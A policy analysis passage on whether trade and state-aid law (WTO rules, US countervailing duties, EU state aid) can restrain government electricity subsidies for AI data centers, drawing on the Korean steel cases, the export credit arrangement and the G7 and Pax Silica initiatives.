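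*Overview subsidies* describes two separate ways a government can respond to another country's subsidy. It can bring a dispute at the WTO. If subsidized imports are hurting its own industry, it can also charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy.

American officials have argued for about a decade over whether cheap electricity subsidizes South Korean steel. These cases are decided under American law, not by the WTO, but the law uses the same three tests. The first was easily met because the US Department of Commerce found that KEPCO, Korea's state-controlled power company, was a public authority, so its electricity sales counted as a financial contribution.

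The department originally found no benefit to the steelmakers, but an appeals court in a related case rejected its method, according to an earlier opinion of the US Court of International Trade. That method relied on whether the steelmakers got a preferential rate. The department later looked at whether KEPCO charged enough to cover its costs and a reasonable return, and concluded that KEPCO did not in 2021.

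The cases have since stalled on specificity. Korea sells industrial power to everyone at standard rates, so the department had to show that steelmakers received a disproportionate share of the subsidy. It first grouped steel with two other industries that use a lot of power, and the court objected. For Hyundai Steel, the department then compared the company's share of Korea's industrial electricity with its share of Korea's total economic output. In *Hyundai Steel Company v. United States* (2026), Judge Claire Kelly of the US Court of International Trade called that comparison illogical because one figure covers only industrial customers and the other covers the whole economy. She sent the case back for the third time.

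In *POSCO v. United States* (2026), a case about another Korean steelmaker, the department conceded that it lacked the evidence to show that the electricity subsidy was specific, and the court accepted this. A year earlier, the court had also upheld the department's decision not to investigate Korea's cheap off-peak power, according to MLex's *US CIT sustains antisubsidy remand on corrosion-resistant steel from South Korea* (2025).

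The disputed duties were small, at 1.08 percent for Hyundai Steel and 0.87 percent for POSCO, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government and Hyundai Steel Win Second Victory*. The department had put the electricity part of Hyundai's duty at only 0.51 percent. The industry also faced American steel tariffs of more than 50 percent at the time, according to the same newspaper's *U.S. Court of International Trade Orders Review of 0.87% Countervailing Duty*.

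A power discount for AI would be easier to challenge on specificity. A discount that a government reserves for data centers is specific in law. Even a standard rate for any customer above 500 MW might have only three or four users, and a small number of recipients is one sign that a subsidy is specific in practice. Judge Kelly also rejected Korea's argument that a standard price list is enough to protect a subsidy from challenge.

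### Why computing escapes

The WTO's subsidies agreement is one of its *Multilateral Agreements on Trade in Goods*. If a government subsidizes a steel mill, another country can measure the harm in lost steel sales and collect a duty when the steel arrives at the port. A data center in Abu Dhabi sells computing time and answers from AI models over the internet, so customs officers have no shipment to tax. The agreement also gives other countries no way to complain about lost sales of a service.

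The WTO has a separate 1995 agreement on services, but it puts almost no limits on subsidies. In Article XV, the members accepted that subsidies can distort trade in services and promised to negotiate rules, but more than 30 years later they have agreed on none. A country that thinks another's subsidy is hurting it may ask for talks, and the other country must give the request "sympathetic consideration" but doesn't have to change anything.

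Another, stronger article of the same agreement generally requires a country that has opened its computer services market to treat foreign companies there as well as its own, including when it gives subsidies, unless it reserved the right not to. An Emirati discount could break this rule if it were only for local owners. But governments compete for foreign projects with discounts for every data center owner in the country, which don't break the rule, however large they are.

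### A ban that may cover the Chinese discounts

The reported Chinese discounts are an exception, because they depend on which goods a data center uses. Article 3.1(b) of the subsidies agreement prohibits subsidies conditional on using domestic instead of imported goods. Chips are goods even if the company that buys them sells a service. The ban also makes complaints simpler, because such a subsidy automatically counts as specific and the complaining country doesn't have to prove harm.

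If the reports are accurate, the discounts probably break this rule, because only data centers with Chinese chips get them. The complaining country would still have to show that the lower price is a benefit, which should be possible if nearby data centers with foreign chips pay full price.

The United States has succeeded with a similar complaint before. In 2010 it objected to Chinese grants for wind turbine makers that used Chinese parts, and China ended the program the following year without a ruling.

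A case over chips is much less likely. The discounts are known mainly from unnamed sources, and a complaint needs a document or a clear pattern of payments. The United States would also be accusing China of favoring its own chips while American export controls keep the best foreign chips out of China. Even if the United States won, its companies might not sell more chips there, because Beijing could drop the condition on the discounts and keep its ban on certain Nvidia products.

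The WTO's court system is a further obstacle. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. If the United States won a ruling against China, China could appeal and leave the case unresolved. The EU and China have set up a substitute appeals process for disputes between them, so a European complaint could get a final ruling. But Europe has no large AI chipmaker on whose behalf the EU could complain.

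### Europe's stricter rules

EU law covers services as well as goods. It generally prohibits aid from public funds that favors particular companies, distorts competition and affects trade between member countries. A government must usually notify the European Commission and wait for approval before giving such aid. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money from the company, going back as far as ten years.

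The Commission has used this authority against subsidized electricity. In 2009 it ordered Italy to recover aid that the aluminum company Alcoa had received through low power prices at two smelters. By the end of 2012 Alcoa had stopped production at both. An AI company would be less likely to leave over such an order, but it would have to return money it had counted on.

The Commission would not object if France's state-owned power company sold electricity to a data center at a low price that a private supplier would also have accepted, because that would not count as aid. Governments can also use exemptions. Since 2025, one exemption has let them pay up to half of the wholesale price on half of a company's electricity use, as long as the reduced price is at least €50 per MWh. This relief is meant mostly for heavy industry that might otherwise leave Europe. Half-price power for a data center's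 whole consumption would go well beyond what this exemption allows.

France and Finland therefore can't use subsidies to compete with each other as freely as two American states can. The EU's trade agreement with Britain also has subsidy rules that cover services, so the EU has some influence over the discounts Britain offers in its AI Growth Zones.

The EU has loosened its limits on subsidies when governments outside the bloc offered more. In 2023 the Commission began letting member states match foreign subsidies for clean-technology factories. Germany used this exception the next year to offer €902 million to the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, which might otherwise have built its plant in the United States. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025. A government could ask for a similar exception to keep a gigawatt data center from moving to the Gulf.

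The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, also allows the Commission to investigate companies that do business in Europe with support from other governments. Companies have to report such support before large takeovers and before bidding for public contracts of at least €250 million. In 2024 the Emirati telecom company e& had to give up an unlimited state guarantee before it could buy part of a European rival.

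The regulation could matter if a Gulf company with subsidized data centers bid to supply computing to a European government. It is less useful against cheap power alone. Half-price electricity lowers the total cost of Epoch AI's site by only 3.5 percent, so the Commission would have trouble showing that the subsidy distorted the European market. The regulation also doesn't help a European country that has lost a training site to the Gulf if the site's owner sells nothing subsidized in Europe.

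### What export credits and steel achieved

Governments have restrained each other's subsidies most successfully in export credits, the loans and guarantees that help foreign customers buy a country's exports. In the 1970s rich countries were undercutting each other's interest rates to win orders for products such as aircraft and power plants. In 1978 a group of them agreed on minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods, in an arrangement run through the OECD. Buyers also have to pay at least 15 percent up front. A government that wants to offer better terms than the rules allow has to tell the others, which may then match those terms.

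The arrangement has lasted for almost half a century, even though it isn't a treaty. Finance ministries liked it because it saved them money. Governments could match the terms a cheater offered, which took away most of the advantage of cheating. WTO rules gave them another reason to comply, because a government whose interest rates follow the arrangement is largely safe from complaints about export subsidies. Brazil joined the part on aircraft in 2007, after years of WTO disputes with Canada over each country's support for its own plane makers.

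The export credit arrangement works less well against countries outside it. China never joined, though it became one of the largest providers of export credit. Wider talks that included China began in 2012 and stopped in 2020. In 2023 the members allowed longer repayment periods, partly to compete with non-members.

Export credits are also easier to police than electricity subsidies. The market interest rate is public, so members can use it as a benchmark. The right price for a data center's power depends on the utility's cost of serving that site, and the contract is often secret. Governments can find each other's data centers in satellite images, but the images wouldn't show whether a site gets discounted power.

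The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity included China, the main subsidizer, but achieved less. The G20, a group of large economies, called for the forum in 2016, when the world had far more steel mills than it needed. The forum's 33 members exchanged figures on capacity and government support, and in 2017 they agreed in principle to end subsidies that kept surplus mills open, but they had no means of enforcing this. China declined to extend the forum's mandate and left at the end of 2019.

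By its own count, China closed mills with a capacity of more than 150 million tonnes in those years. But it had announced most of those cuts before the forum existed, much as it later capped aluminum capacity for its own reasons. The surplus has since returned. In 2025 the OECD expected global excess steel capacity to grow from about 600 million tonnes in 2024 to 721 million in 2027. The forum did produce better figures, which governments then used to justify tariffs.

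Power subsidies for AI resemble export credits in that only a small number of countries can host the largest sites. But some of those countries see the industry as a matter of national power and would accept a loss to keep it, which makes the subsidies more like steel subsidies.

### What governments have signed so far

None of the current international initiatives on AI and energy limits subsidies. The G7 adopted an energy and AI work plan in October 2025, in which its energy ministers promised to "ensure access to secure, reliable, durable, and affordable energy supply" for AI data centers (G7, 2025). A government could cite this promise to justify subsidizing power. The ministers also planned to share advice on where to put data centers and how to manage their demand. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the plan.

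The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject in Paris in May 2026. According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), AI's energy impact was a point of disagreement with the United States, and the final text addresses that impact only in terms of energy consumption. The ministers acknowledged that AI will put growing pressure on power grids and encouraged "voluntary sharing of knowledge and best practices" (G7, 2026). If the members had trouble agreeing on how to describe AI's energy use, they are unlikely to agree soon on who may subsidize it.

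A month later the leaders came closer to addressing subsidies, though not for AI. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they repeated their concern about "non-market policies and practices" and global excess capacity. They proposed to keep exchanging information and to raise awareness in other countries, but set no limits on themselves.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, includes many more of the relevant countries. Its declaration, which appears with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), covers energy and data centers as well as chips and minerals. The signatories want to protect private investment from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". But they also want to cooperate on "infrastructure, and incentives", and incentives are often subsidies.

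The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group now has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The Emirates are a member, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes an American promise to reaffirm ties with them after the war. The Emirates compete with several EU countries for data centers, so a subsidy limit among the group's members could affect real projects.

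Nothing in the declaration would enforce a limit on power subsidies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new chip policies. Bean thinks the group is still well placed to coordinate its members, but notes that critics also object to the absence of Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence matters for power subsidies because the country ranks near the top of Carnegie's list of data center locations.

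At the June summit, 35 economies also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They plan joint research on energy infrastructure and want to help companies invest in data centers together. The statement mentions "fair competition" once and does not define it.

The United States has written stricter language for trade agreements. Model treaty text from USTR, the office that negotiates American trade deals, lists subsidies among non-market practices, including those that governments pay through state banks and investment funds. But it covers subsidies "in pursuit of non-market industrial policy objectives", which seems aimed at China. Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI projects might also fit that description, though the US government would probably deny that a tax exemption in Virginia does.

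### Restraint or joint investment?

The main reason for allies to limit subsidies is to save money. If they hosted 10 GW of data centers and sold them electricity at half price, the discounts would cost about $3 billion a year. Most of that would go to companies that would have built in one of those countries anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against such subsidies, and point out that a government able to speed up approvals can ask developers for clean power or investment in the grid in return.

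A limit on power subsidies alone would be easy to get around, because governments could offer bigger tax breaks instead. A useful agreement would have to cover both, and the US federal government would have to persuade the many states that now use tax breaks to compete.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather have allies build together. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and more than China. Although these countries can't pool the power itself, since a dam in Finland can't run a data center in Texas, they can pool sites by giving each other's companies the same quick approvals. They can also expand the supply of equipment that all of them are short of.

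Transformers are a good candidate, because the average wait for a large one in North America has more than doubled since before the pandemic. In 2025 the manufacturer Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia. Spending $300 million a year could finance $2.3 billion of construction, enough for about five factories of that size. These would shorten the wait for every country that buys from them, rather than helping one data center as a discount does.

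Partners in a joint investment would still argue over who gets the data centers, and the EU's slow progress with its gigafactories suggests that shared programs can lose years to procedure. Public money for transformer factories is also a subsidy. Because transformers are goods, that subsidy would come under WTO rules that don't cover a data center's power discount.

The main objection to limiting subsidies is that countries outside the agreement would win the projects. If France and Finland stopped offering discounts, Saudi Arabia could offer more. But a country that can connect a site to the grid several months sooner doesn't need to match the discount. A country would lose the most projects by limiting subsidies if waiting times are already about equal and its government can't shorten them.

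The objection is weaker for China, since American companies won't move their frontier training there. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that China could catch up if democracies build more slowly, and that a close race would push everyone to cut corners on safety. A subsidy limit would add to that risk only if it reduced the total computing the allies built. If their discounts mostly change where projects are built, ending them would reduce that total very little.

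The United States also has some leverage over countries outside an agreement, which the export credit group never had. The Gulf states need American chips, so Washington could make a limit on power subsidies a condition of export licenses, just as it got the Emirates to cut AI ties with China. So far it has asked for investment in American data centers instead.

An agreement could start with G7 members reporting to each other what they give data centers in cheap power and tax relief, once the United States takes over the presidency in 2027. The existing work plan wouldn't be enough, because it mainly covers sharing data that isn't commercially sensitive, and prices in power contracts are usually confidential for commercial reasons.
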